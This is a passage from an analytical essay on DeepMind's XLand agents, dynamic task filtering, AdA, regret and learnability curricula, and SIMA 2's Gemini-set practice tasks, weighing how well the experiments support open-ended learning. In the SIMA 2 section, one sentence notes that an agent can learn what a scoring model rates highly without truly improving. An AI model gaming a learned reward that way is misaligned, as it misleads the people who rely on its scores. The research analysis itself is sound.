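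- The agent has not mastered the task: $\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > 450] < 0.1$.
- The agent reliably beats the random player: $\Pr[R_{\text{agent}} > R_{\text{random}} + 2] > 0.9$.
- The random player does badly: $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}] < 5$.

$R$ is the total reward in an episode, from 0 to 900. With ten episodes, an estimated probability below 0.1 has to be 0, and one above 0.9 has to be 1. So in all ten, the agent must score at most 450 and beat the random player by more than 2 points.

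Here is how the tests would treat three invented tasks.

| | Stay near a cube in an open room | Carry a pyramid past a guard | Hold a sphere behind a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ten scores | 780, 795, 800, 810, 815, 820, 830, 840, 850, 860 | 6 once, 0 nine times | 40, 75, 110, 130, 160, 190, 220, 260, 310, 380 |
| Random player's ten scores | 0, 0, 0, 15, 40, 85, 130, 190, 240, 300 | 0 every time | 0 eight times, 3, 7 |
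| Agent's episodes above 450 (must be 0) | 10: fail | 0: pass | 0: pass |
| Episodes won by more than 2 (must be 10) | 10: pass | 1: fail | 10: pass |
| Random player's average (must be below 5) | 100: fail | 0: pass | 1: pass |
| Decision | Reject, too easy | Reject, too hard | Accept |

The cube task fails both because the agent has already mastered it and because even random movement earns a fair amount of reward. The pyramid task fails because the agent scored in only one episode out of ten. The sphere task passes because the agent always earns some reward but has plenty of room to improve.

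The filter accepts different tasks as the agent changes, even if the thresholds stay fixed. Suppose the agent gets better at finding spheres and scores 470 in one trial out of ten. The estimated chance of exceeding 450 is then 0.1, which is no longer below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter starts to reject such tasks. If the agent also learns to get past the guard and scores at least 3 points every time, the pyramid task becomes acceptable.

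These example thresholds are strict enough to exclude a task in which the agent scores well half the time and gets nothing otherwise, although the agent might learn a lot from it. For their own runs, Stooke and colleagues list much looser settings, which the system could then adjust. The agent has to beat the random player by more than 7.5 points in at least one episode, and the filter treats a task as solved only if the agent scores above 375 in all ten. The listed limit for the random player's average is 0, but no task could have an average strictly below 0, so the system must have applied that test a little differently from the published formula.

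The system compares the agent with a random player to check that the agent's actions make a difference. Stooke and colleagues suggest replacing the random player with an older copy of the agent. The comparison would then show whether the agent had recently improved at a task, which is closer to the curricula that favour tasks on which the learner is making progress.

Dynamic task generation selects from tasks made with the same building blocks throughout and does not invent new kinds of task. Its filter only changed which proposals reached the agent. The basic collection of worlds came from a simpler curriculum of the same type. There, a single agent learned to find a yellow object, starting in one open room. The program repeatedly altered an existing world, let the agent try the new version 100 times, and kept it if the agent scored in at least one attempt but in fewer than half. As the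 agent got better at finding its way, the surviving worlds developed longer routes, forks and narrow paths.

### Adjusting the filter

Thresholds that help a beginner may hold back a more experienced agent. For instance, a rule that drops tasks once an agent scores above 375 would stop it from mastering them. The researchers did not know the best settings in advance, so they used population-based training, in which several agents train side by side with different settings and better agents replace worse ones.

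Each agent had its own thresholds and therefore its own mix of tasks. After the first 500 million timesteps, the system compared agents every 100 million timesteps, or roughly every half hour. When one agent was clearly better than another (judged by the percentile measure from the third generation on), the system replaced the weaker agent's network, thresholds and current tasks with copies of the stronger one's.

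The system then gave each copied setting a 50% chance of changing at random. The required margin over the random player, for example, went up or down by a factor of 1.2, and the required probabilities moved by 0.1. The two agents then trained separately again, so their different settings had time to show an effect. The system never replaced the same agent twice within 250 million timesteps.

The comparison used validation tasks that were in neither the training set nor the final test set. The agents trained on different tasks, so one with an easy mix could have earned more reward without being more capable. If its narrow curriculum left it weak elsewhere, it would do worse on the validation tasks. Those tasks still came from XLand, so population based training could only favour curricula that improved performance there.

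### Passing skills to a new generation

Over days, the researchers replaced whole populations of agents, starting each of the five generations with untrained networks. From the second generation on, new agents spent their first 4 billion timesteps, or about 22 hours, learning partly by distillation, which trained them to choose actions with probabilities similar to those of the previous generation's best agent.

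The new agents imitated their teacher only when they had not just received a reward. This let them learn from the teacher how to reach a goal and still find a better way of staying there. After 4 billion timesteps, they stopped imitating it and trained on reward alone.

The best agent of each generation also became a co-player for later generations. At the start, the only co-players were one that did nothing and one that acted at random. Even a few trained agents add a lot of variety, because each behaves differently depending on its goal. An agent trying to hold a cube presents a different challenge from the same agent trying to hide. The best agents also joined the reference group for validation scores, so each generation could raise the standard for the next.

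In the first two generations, the objective that encouraged exploration was self reward-play, which rewards an agent for achieving its goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. If the goal is to have the black cube near the yellow sphere, the agent earns a point for bringing them together and another for pulling them apart. The reward is

$$r_t^{\text{srp}} = |r_t - r_{t-1}|,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward at timestep $t$. The formula gives 1 whenever the ordinary reward switches between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise. After each switch, training treats the next one as a fresh problem, so the agent learns to make each switch as quickly as it can.

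Under the ordinary objective, an agent can't see whether it is earning reward, and if it might already be, moving things around risks losing that reward. Self reward-play gives the agent a reason to keep interacting with the world. The agent also has a good chance of completing the reverse task, because it has just made the change it has to undo. Stooke and colleagues compare this to an earlier method in which one agent alters a scene and another has to restore it, except that here the same agent does both.

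Self reward-play does not train an agent to keep its goal satisfied, which is what the ordinary score measures. After two generations, the best agent earned some reward on 91% of the test tasks, but its score at the 10th percentile was only 23% of the reference level. Until the switch to the ordinary reward, population-based training had selected agents only for participation, the share of tasks on which they earned any reward.

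### What changed and what stayed fixed

The mix of tasks changed in response to the agents. From the third generation on, they faced stronger co-players and more competitive games, and had fewer ways to meet their goals. They also had to change more conditions in the starting scene to score. Stooke and colleagues point out that nobody directed the system to make these changes. Part of the rise in opponents' strength probably came from adding the best agent of each generation to the pool. The measurements also follow only one agent per population.

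The researchers set the schedule on which the co-players and the validation yardstick changed, although how strong these became depended on what earlier agents had learned. The researchers also decided to change the objective after the second generation. So they could not start the process and leave it to run by itself.

The objects, the four relations, the physics and the controls stayed the same throughout. Population based training could adjust the numbers in the three acceptance tests, but it could not change their form or add a fourth test. XLand's reward depends only on the current state of the world, so no goal could require a player to touch the red floor first and the blue floor afterwards.

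Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, expected these fixed features to limit what the agents could do. Writing in a personal capacity in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, he gave a rule of thumb that a network can handle new values of a feature only if that feature varied during training. For example, an agent that has only gone to yellow pyramids may not have learned to look for a pyramid of whatever colour its goal specifies.

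He therefore predicted that the agents would fail outside XLand, unless the new environment looked very similar, and would also fail at goals that XLand's language could not express. His example of such a goal was "move all the pyramids near each other". The language has no word for "all", so it cannot state this as a general rule for any number of pyramids, although three "near" conditions can express it in a world with one pyramid of each colour.

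## How far do the 2021 results support the claim?

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents and tested them on games and worlds kept out of training. Each agent in the final generation trained for about 200 billion timesteps. The main test used 11,746 program-generated tasks. A smaller test used 42 hand-designed tasks, including versions of capture the flag, hide and seek and king of the hill.

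### Scores on the generated tasks

The scores rose a long way after the second generation, when the researchers switched from self reward-play to the ordinary reward.

| Score on the generated test tasks | Best agent of generation 2 | Final agent, generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score at the 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Median normalised score | 79% | 112% |

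A score above 100% means an agent did better than the best mixture of agents from the fixed reference group. If the best mixture earns 400 points in a game and a new agent earns 448, the new agent scores 112%. The final agent scored 112% or more in half of the test games.

The reference group was not very strong. One member never moved and another acted at random. The other five were earlier agents from the project, trained on simpler or narrower versions of the test games, such as games whose goals have only one condition. A median of 112% shows that the new agent outperformed these earlier agents, but not how it compares with a person or with the best possible play.

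Participation is a weak measure of competence, because an agent that reaches its goal by accident and immediately leaves it counts the same as one that satisfies it for nearly two minutes. The best evidence of competence is the 10th-percentile score, which shows that in nine out of ten test games the agent earned at least 82% of what the best reference mixture could earn. It was therefore usually competitive with the older agents, but in a hard game that can still mean a low score. If the best mixture averages only 20 points out of a possible 900, 82% of that is about 16. Stooke and colleagues report competence on the generated tasks in normalised scores rather than raw rewards, so readers can't tell how often the agent's raw scores were this low.

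The same problem affects one of the paper's more striking findings. The agent's normalised scores were higher in more competitive games, in games with more conditions, and in tasks where it had to change more of the starting scene. The researchers conclude that the agent improved most in the hardest parts of XLand. But agents trained on simple goals are a poor reference for complicated ones. A weak reference score would raise the new agent's normalised score in these games even if it played them only moderately well.

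The agent scored nothing on about 5% of the generated tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that nearly all of these required the agent to make a co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In one other task, a rare physics bug had put the target object out of reach. They judged that a human couldn't solve any of the failed tasks either. The agent scored in every remaining task, which is the basis for the abstract's claim about "humanly solvable" levels.

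The researchers judged these tasks impossible after seeing that the agent had failed them, and they report no trials with human players. Their reasoning is plausible, because a player can't force a co-player to pick something up. But excluding the tasks hides a weakness, because the agent also failed a similar task that the researchers had designed to be solvable, with a co-player that would follow the agent around.

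### Behaviour on the hand-made tasks

The agent earned some reward in 36 of the 42 hand-made tasks and none in the other six. Two of those six involved leading a co-player to a particular floor, and a third involved herding a co-player towards some objects. The other three tasks were climbing to a higher floor using objects, crossing a wide gap, and finding an indirect route to a cube the agent could see.

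The agent averaged 585 points across all 42 tasks. No policy can earn more than 900, so this is at least 65% of the best possible average, and far more than the agent could earn from an occasional lucky timestep. But the average includes some very easy tasks, such as one that rewards the agent for staying where it starts.

On some tasks, the agents also improved in ways that participation alone doesn't measure. In one, the agent has to keep a sphere from reaching the bottom of a slope without holding it. The generation 4 and generation 5 agents both participated in this task, but only the later one was good at it. The generation 4 agent repeatedly lifted the sphere and dropped it, scoring only while it was in the air. The generation 5 agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked it with its body. It often trapped the sphere against a wall and then scored for the rest of the game.

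The researchers' best evidence of flexible behaviour comes from a task in which the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp. The program that builds the training worlds never produces this situation. The agent first moved around the base of the raised floor as if looking for a way up, then started throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed partly on the raised floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, and its estimate of future reward rose sharply. It then walked up the slab to the pyramid.

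Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have been throwing things to look for a hidden ramp, or because it had learned to disturb its surroundings whenever it didn't know what to do. The slab may have landed where it did by luck, but freezing it and walking up it were useful responses. DeepMind acknowledged that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but said that they occurred consistently, and posted videos of agents reaching the same pyramid in several ways. Without a success rate, it is hard to judge how reliable the skill was. The agent also failed whenever it needed to build several ramps to climb several floors.

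In the trial-and-error test, a black cube and a yellow cube both had to be near a purple one but not near each other. One solution is a line with the purple cube in the middle. The agent first brought the cubes together, which left the black and yellow ones too close to each other. About ten seconds in, it looked at the result and started to rearrange the cubes. It kept rearranging them until it hit on a correct layout after about 50 seconds, and then it stopped.

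The agent had to judge the layout by eye, and its estimate of future reward stayed low even after it succeeded, which suggests that it was unsure. Across the test tasks, however, the researchers could tell from the network's internal activity whether the agent was currently meeting its goal, with at least 80% accuracy when they weighted successful and unsuccessful moments equally.

Several failures involved situations that were missing from the training worlds. In one task, the agent had to build a bridge across a chasm to reach the target object, but it fell in and couldn't get out. The training worlds had no inescapable traps, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to assume they could never get stuck.

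The agent's failure to lead a co-player is more revealing, because it suggests that the agent's trial and error is a habit of moving objects around rather than a general strategy for finding out how something works. The agent can't see the co-player's goal, so it would have to try different movements and watch how the co-player responds. It didn't do this, even though it experimented with cubes for most of a minute.

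### How new were the test tasks?

Most of the test results come from generated tasks, which closely resemble the training tasks. Stooke and colleagues generated both in a similar way, from the same relations, objects and terrain. During training, the system rejected any game that matched a test game, even in different colours, and any world that matched a test world. It allowed near matches, so a training game could differ from a test game by a single condition in one player's goal. Because XLand varies smoothly, games this similar often require similar behaviour. In Chollet's terms, much of the test measured only local generalisation.

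However, the agent can't have memorised its tasks, because the test combined new games with new worlds. The agent had also never played with five of the seven test co-players. Doing well in XLand therefore required a broader kind of generalisation than most reinforcement learning research had tested. In Procgen, for example, the levels are new but each game keeps the same aim.

The researchers' stronger reply is that training could not have produced some of the hand-made tasks and would almost never have produced others. The missing ramp is the clearest example, and the agent's success there is hard to explain as practice on similar worlds. But the 42 tasks also include ordinary ones, such as finding a cube in a complex world. The researchers do not score the tasks outside the training distribution separately, so 36 out of 42 overstates how well the agent did on unfamiliar problems.

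Hide and seek falls somewhere in between. The game was not in the training set, but the agents had played games in which they had to see the other player while that player pursued a different goal. To study how the skill developed, the researchers saved a version of a generation 5 agent every 10 billion timesteps, 13 in all, and played every version against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better at both hiding and seeking, although the versions had never trained against one another. The agents evidently used what they had learned in other games, but hide and seek required skills close to ones they had practised.

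The researchers also had the 13 versions play a form of chicken, a game in which a player does best by dominating an opponent who gives way, but both get nothing if both try to dominate. Later versions cooperated more with copies of themselves and were more likely to dominate the earliest versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may only work when both players are capable of it. Hand-made tests like this one can reveal behaviour that nobody specifically trained for, but they don't show which part of the training produced it.

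All of these tests took place inside XLand, so they can't settle Rohin Shah's prediction that the agents would fail elsewhere. TechTalks concluded that an agent can generalise to "various kinds of tasks in the same environment" if it has a rich enough environment, the right network and enough experience. That is a fair summary of what the tests measured, and it attributes the generalisation only partly to open-ended learning.

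### Training without each component

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the system and trained new agents to find out which parts mattered, a kind of experiment called an ablation.

In one set of ablations on early training, agents trained from scratch with the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion timesteps. The researchers then removed dynamic task generation (the filter that rejects tasks that are too easy or too hard), self reward-play, and one feature of self reward-play. Participation fell significantly each time, and agents with none of these methods learned no meaningful behaviour. The filter therefore helped agents get started, when most random tasks would have given them no reward to learn from.

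The other main set resembled the third generation. Agents began by imitating a teacher that had trained with self reward-play, and they trained for 20 billion timesteps in total. The researchers compared their normalised scores at the 10th percentile:

- Replacing population-based training with a simple sweep across eight agents reduced the best agent's score by about 20%.
- Replacing the goal-attention network as well, with a simpler design, reduced the score by about another 30%.
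- Removing dynamic task generation "whilst keeping other aspects constant" reduced it by about 65%.

The 20% and 30% losses are cumulative, because the researchers replaced the network in a system that already lacked population-based training. The wording doesn't make clear whether the 65% loss also builds on these changes, which greatly affects how much of the performance can be credited to the filter. If the full system scores 100 and the 30% loss is a share of what remained after the first change, the score after both changes is 100 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 56. The 65% figure can then be read in three ways.

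| Possible meaning of the 65% loss | Score with the filter | Score without it | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers removed only the filter | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| They removed it last and measured the loss from the previous step | 56 | 20 | 36 |
| They removed it last and measured the loss from the full system | 56 | 35 | 21 |

Replacing the network lowers performance by 24 points on the same scale. The filter was therefore either the most important of the three components or about as important as the network. The researchers describe dynamic task generation as "particularly important" in their introduction, which fits the larger losses better.

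Choosing tasks to suit the agent helped, however the results are read. This is the paper's most direct evidence that adapting the tasks caused the agents to improve. It is much weaker evidence that agents need adaptive tasks. These runs lasted only about a tenth as long as the final agent's training, so the agents without the filter might have been learning more slowly and could have caught up later. The researchers also plot only the spread among agents in a population, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

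Stooke and colleagues could reply that the delay matters because, in a space as large as XLand, an agent that trains on random tasks may waste so much experience that it never becomes capable with any realistic amount of computing power. That would support a practical version of the necessity claim, but it would only show that random sampling is inadequate. Researchers could design a much better fixed distribution, for example by leaving out impossible and trivial tasks before training starts and including a mix of easy and hard ones.

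The effect of the task mix could be separated from the effect of its timing by recording every task that the filter accepted during a successful run, then training a new agent on those tasks in random order. If the new agent did equally well, the filter's value would lie in selecting good tasks. If it did worse, adapting the tasks to the agent's progress would matter too. The published ablations don't include this comparison, so they don't separate the two effects.

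The 20% loss from removing population-based training is also hard to interpret, because that method adjusted the learning rate (how much the network changes with each update) as well as the filter's thresholds. Some of the loss may therefore come from a less well-tuned learning algorithm rather than from a change in the tasks.

The agent did clearly worse with a simpler network, even though both versions used dynamic task generation. This counts against a strong sufficiency claim. The network may also have helped the agent cope with a new goal. In one experiment, the researchers changed the agent's goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. Over 500 simple tasks, the agent did almost exactly as well as when it started with the new goal. The researchers suggest this is arguably because the network keeps the agent's memory of the world separate from its current goal.

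In a final ablation, the researchers kept training the fourth generation after starting the fifth. The fifth overtook it, even when both had trained for the same amount of time. This supports restarting with new networks, but the benefit may not depend on new challenges. The researchers cite earlier work in which a new agent learned faster and performed better by imitating an older one on the same task. The result also complicates the abstract's statement that the agent "never stops learning", since the system made better progress by replacing its agents than by continuing to train them.

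### Thirty minutes of extra training

Stooke and colleagues also tested whether the final agent could quickly learn tasks that were difficult for it. They chose some of the hand-made tasks and fine-tuned the agent on each, which meant training it for another 100 million timesteps, or about 30 minutes on their hardware. They didn't use the task filter or population-based training for this. For comparison, they trained new agents from scratch on the same tasks for the same time.

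| Agent | Average reward as a share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 30 minutes | 9% |
| Final agent with no extra training | 39% |
| Final agent after 30 minutes of extra training | 77% |

Even a perfect player would usually earn less than 900 because it needs time to reach the objects, so these figures understate how close each agent came to perfect play. In most tasks, the agents that started from scratch never scored. One of the fine-tuned agents learned to lead a co-player to the right floor, a task the original agent had always failed. The network could therefore learn this skill, although its earlier training had not taught it.

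The researchers also report an average improvement of 340%, which seems inconsistent with a rise from 39% to 77%. The larger figure is probably the average of the percentage gains on individual tasks. An improvement from 10 points to 100 on one task would count as a 900% gain, even though it adds little to the total reward.

The experiment shows that earlier training in XLand was very useful for learning new XLand tasks, but not that the earlier training had to be open-ended. Showing that would also have required fine-tuning an agent that had trained for 200 billion timesteps on a fixed distribution of tasks. That agent might have adapted just as quickly, or it might have learned too little to help.

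The agent's "30 minutes" of training covered 100 million timesteps, which would take about 154 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed, so the figure doesn't show that the agent learned as quickly as a person. The original 200 billion timesteps would take about 845 years. The results are therefore much better evidence of breadth within XLand than of general capability in Chollet's sense of learning new skills efficiently.

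### Better-chosen tasks or endless new ones?

The paper's title suggests that open-ended learning, a continuing supply of new challenges, made the agents capable. The main ablation compares two ways of choosing tasks from the same fixed task space. One group of agents trained on tasks filtered to suit their current ability, and the other trained on whatever tasks the program generated. Neither group was likely to run out of new games, so the ablation doesn't test the effect of a continuing supply.

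The filter can only reject proposed tasks, so the agents without it had at least as wide a range of tasks available, yet they did worse. A difference in the supply of new tasks therefore can't explain the result. The obvious explanation is that the filter picked tasks from which the agents could learn more. The result supports adaptive curricula more directly than it supports unlimited novelty.

Other researchers have cited the work as evidence for training on a broad range of tasks. *Banyan* (2026), which introduces a generated environment for studying how the variety of training tasks affects transfer, lists XLand among the environments showing that "broad task distributions can support zero-shot generalization". Like Clark's comparison with pre-training, this reading doesn't require the tasks to keep changing. But the XLand experiments don't isolate the effect of breadth either, because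 they don't compare agents trained on many games with agents trained on few.

A defender of the title could cite the definition that Hughes and colleagues later proposed, which requires an open-ended process to be learnable as well as novel. Random XLand tasks are new, but many are useless to a beginner. On this view, the filter made the stream of tasks open-ended for the agent, and without it the stream was no longer open-ended. This description of the filter is reasonable, although the formal definition concerns an observer's predictions rather than an agent's rewards.

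Even then, the ablation would test only whether the tasks need to be learnable. To test whether they also need to stay new, researchers would have to keep the filter and limit the supply of games, for example to 1,000 for one group of agents and 100,000 for another. If both groups did equally well on held-out tasks, most of the novelty would have been unnecessary. A more demanding experiment would add new relations and object types during training, and compare those agents with agents whose task space stayed the same.

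## What happened when later agents were trained on larger generated worlds?

Eighteen months after the XLand paper, another DeepMind team used the same approach to train an agent called AdA in a richer version of the same world (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*). Whereas the 2021 agent had to play an unfamiliar game well at the first attempt, AdA got several attempts at each task and had to use the early ones to find out how the task worked.

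### How AdA trained

XLand 2.0 keeps the terrain, objects and goals of the first version and adds production rules, each with a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The designers can hide all or part of a rule from the agent. An agent that has to hold a purple cube may start in a world without one and have to discover by experiment which objects to combine, and some combinations are dead ends. The team estimates that there are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

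Each attempt, or trial, lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier trials. In training, AdA had between one and six trials per task. Its network doesn't change during a test, so any improvement between trials comes from what it remembers, as with the coin-guessing policy that counts heads. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the agent learns how to learn.

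AdA's network is a Transformer, the design behind most language models. The single-player version had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion timesteps. Its curriculum was prioritised level replay, which stores and reuses tasks with high estimated regret. The curriculum picked tasks from a fixed pool of 25 billion that the team had generated beforehand, rather than creating new ones, and the selection changed during training.

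### AdA and human players

On more than 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, AdA scored higher on its last trial when it was given more trials. The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. The median scores of both rose with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply as the people on most of the tasks.

In one of these tasks, Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA spent its first trial or two trying different pairs of objects until it found the solution or reached a dead end. In later trials it chose the right objects and combined them more efficiently. With eight trials, it scored nearly as well as a version that had trained further on the hand-made tasks.

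The comparison is better evidence of how fast each side improved than of how skilled it was. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the team also rescaled each side's scores by its own best result, which removes any difference in level between them. AdA also had far more practice before the test. Its 100 billion timesteps, at 7.5 a second, equal about 420 years of play. AdA learns new XLand tasks in minutes, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than anything the 2021 agent showed, but Chollet's measure would also take those 420 years into account.

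People could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, the player has to use one object to move another, which almost never happens in XLand's generated tasks. Showing AdA human demonstrations before it played worked remarkably well on some tasks, but could not make up for limitations in its training. AdA's abilities were therefore limited to XLand 2.0, and even there it struggled with situations that the generator rarely produced.

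### What more tasks and a larger network added

The Adaptive Agents Team tested the effect of limiting the supply of tasks while keeping the curriculum in place, which the 2021 experiments had not done. It trained agents on a smaller and a larger pool of tasks, using the same curriculum method to choose from each.

| | Smaller pool | Larger pool |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Games | 50,000 | 500,000 |
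| Tasks (worlds × games) | 200 million | 25 billion |
| Average episodes per world | 37,500 | 3,000 |
| Average episodes per game | 3,000 | 300 |

The last two rows are rough estimates for a run as long as AdA's main one. If an episode averages 3.5 trials of medium length, 100 billion timesteps is about 150 million episodes.

Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, especially at the 20th percentile, and the larger of two networks benefited more from the larger pool. By the estimate above, an agent would not have played through even the smaller pool once. It would have kept meeting new combinations of worlds and games, but it would have seen the worlds and games themselves thousands of times. The team suspects that large networks are prone to overfitting a small pool, learning its particulars instead of skills that carry over.

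A wider pool of tasks therefore helped, even with an adaptive curriculum. But both pools were fixed before training started, so the result fits Clark's explanation that the 2021 agent became general through broad pre-training at least as well as it fits the idea that training must keep supplying new challenges.

The team also compared its curricula with uniform sampling, in which every task in a fixed but varied pool is equally likely to come up. Both adaptive curricula clearly outperformed uniform sampling, and they needed less experience and less computing power. Prioritised level replay did best, particularly when the agent had many trials, and an updated version of the 2021 filter came second. The team trained one agent per condition, on the grounds that repeated runs of AdA varied little. Like the 2021 ablations, the comparison doesn't show how a better-chosen fixed set would have done.

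Bigger networks did better too, especially on the harder test tasks and when the agent had more trials to learn from. But a Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. It overtook the smaller one only after spending its first 4 billion timesteps partly imitating a small teacher. As in 2021, the curriculum needed a suitable network. A plain recurrent network, an older design with a more limited memory, could not adapt at all in these tasks.

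### The plateau

Hughes and colleagues, four of whom had worked on AdA, later used it as an example of finite open-endedness. An observer trying to predict what each new version of the agent can do at first sees it gain unexpected abilities, in an order that makes sense because the curriculum moves from simpler tasks to harder ones. After about a month of training, novelty starts to level off. They attribute this to the limited richness of the task space and the size of the network. They write that AdA "would almost certainly not be open-ended" with ten times as much computing power.

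There is little evidence for the exact figure. The Adaptive Agents Team wrote in 2023 only that its models had not finished improving, though their gains "had slowed". Gains in an average score are also an imperfect measure of novelty, since an agent could learn a surprising skill that hardly changes its median score, or raise the median by getting faster at things it can already do. Still, the diagnosis fits the experiments, in which a larger pool and a larger network each improved the results.

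Hughes and colleagues conclude that AdA would need "an even richer environment and an even more capable agent" to stay open-ended for longer. In this system, engineers would have to supply both. The plateau is therefore a problem for the sufficiency claim, but it is not evidence for or against the necessity claim.

### When random sampling did as well

Regret-based curricula did not always beat random sampling. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading ones in JaxNav, a simulator in which wheeled robots use laser range readings to navigate around obstacles. When several robots had to navigate at once, the curricula did no better than training on randomly drawn levels.

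The trouble lay in how these curricula estimate regret. Regret is the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward, which nobody knows for most levels. One common stand-in replaces the best possible reward with the best the agent has ever achieved on the level:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big).$$

$R_{\max}$ is that best result, $V(o_t)$ is the agent's forecast of its reward at timestep $t$, and $T$ is the length of the episode. Suppose a robot always reaches the goal on some level, for a reward of 1, but keeps forecasting 0.6 because it can't see much of the floor. The score is 0.4, which makes the level look promising even though the robot has nothing left to learn there. On a level it has never solved, $R_{\max}$ is 0, so the same forecast gives a negative score.

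Rutherford and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they scored 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the agent never solved to those it always solved. The first estimate was unrelated to how much the agent could learn from a level and rose slightly with its success rate. A second common estimate did a little better, but was so noisy that it also favoured levels the agent had mastered, so a good part of the training was wasted.

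Their simpler replacement scores each level by its learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent solves the level. This multiplies the chance of a success to learn from by the room left for improvement. A level that the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.09, and one that it always or never solves scores 0. By default, the agent tries 5,000 random levels, and the method keeps the 1,000 most learnable. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on an even mix of these and new random levels, and the process repeats.

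This method beat both random sampling and the regret-based curricula in all four settings: JaxNav with one robot and with several, a standard set of grid mazes, and a grid-world relative of XLand. In one demanding test, the researchers ran each trained agent on 10,000 random but solvable levels, then ran it again on the small percentage where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't count against it. The new method uses extra experience to sort the levels, so in two of the settings the researchers gave it fewer training updates to match the computing time of a leading rival. With several robots, they matched only the number of updates, which makes that comparison less even.

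Adapting the tasks therefore helped when the curriculum measured the right thing. Exact regret also worked well in cases simple enough to calculate it. A regret-based curriculum may have beaten random sampling for AdA but not for the robots because most random XLand tasks teach an agent very little, so even a rough measure can improve on chance, while a random floor plan probably gives a robot some useful practice. All four settings were narrow, each with a fixed level generator, and the current learnability formula only suits tasks that end in success or failure. Researchers have continued to refine the scores for regret in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) and for novelty in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025).

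### SIMA 2 and what it inherited

AdA learned everything from its own play. By 2025, Google DeepMind was building its game-playing agents on foundation models, large models first trained on a broad body of human data. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) trained a small version of the company's Gemini model to play three-dimensional games by watching the screen and using a keyboard and mouse.

Most of SIMA 2's training was not open-ended. Most of the new data came from human play labelled with written instructions. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks people had suggested. All of this training took place in ten environments, seven of them commercial games. On new tasks in these environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and almost as often as experienced human players.

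The team then tested SIMA 2 in games kept out of its training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, and SIMA 1 in only two. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up something beside it, while SIMA 2 managed a range of harder tasks. People who had never played these games succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks at their first attempt. The team warns against reading much into that comparison, because people tended to run out of time and the agent tended to explore badly.

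SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game with an unfamiliar suction tool, while a person told it what to do next. It could find its way to landmarks in photorealistic scenes. These environments vary more than AdA's, since the games come from different studios and have different rules, menus and graphics. Most of the games still have a lot in common, such as gathering materials and crafting tools.

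Some of that breadth clearly came from Gemini. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English. It also correctly interprets an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Minecraft is one of the most written-about games in the world, so Gemini had already been trained on a good deal of text about it. ASKA is a better test of breadth that didn't come from Gemini, because it only came out in 2024.

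Pretraining alone did not give Gemini the ability to play. Without gameplay training, the small Gemini model succeeded on only 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 1 had plenty of gameplay training but had to learn language from scratch, and it could do very little in a new game. SIMA 2's breadth therefore seems to depend on both pretraining and gameplay training. We can't calculate how much each contributed from these results, because SIMA 2 also had reinforcement learning and an extra game, and the scores for Gemini without gameplay training come from the training environments rather than the held-out games.

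### Practising on tasks that Gemini sets

The SIMA Team added something much closer to open-ended learning after the main training. One Gemini model watches the game and proposes a task that SIMA 2 could probably do from its current position. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts. The first model can use low scores to set more tasks of the kind the agent does badly, so the tasks change in response to the agent's performance.

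The team first left out the task-setting and had SIMA 2 practise a fixed list of ASKA tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. At first the agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game. These scores are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because the team tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised, and the Gemini model that scored the test had also supplied the rewards in training. An agent can learn what a particular model scores highly without getting as much better at the tasks as its scores suggest.

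The full version, in which Gemini set the tasks, was given a more independent test. A person instructed the trained agent step by step through ASKA's technology tree, the order in which players unlock new tools and buildings. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 had and built a shelter within an hour. It had at first been unable to use the crafting menu, but Gemini had made it practise until it could.

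The original SIMA 2 had never practised in ASKA, so this comparison shows that practice helps, but not that generated tasks are better practice than a fixed list. The team trained one agent on generated tasks and another on a fixed list but did not put the two through the same test, so this work lacks the comparison that matters most for the necessity claim.

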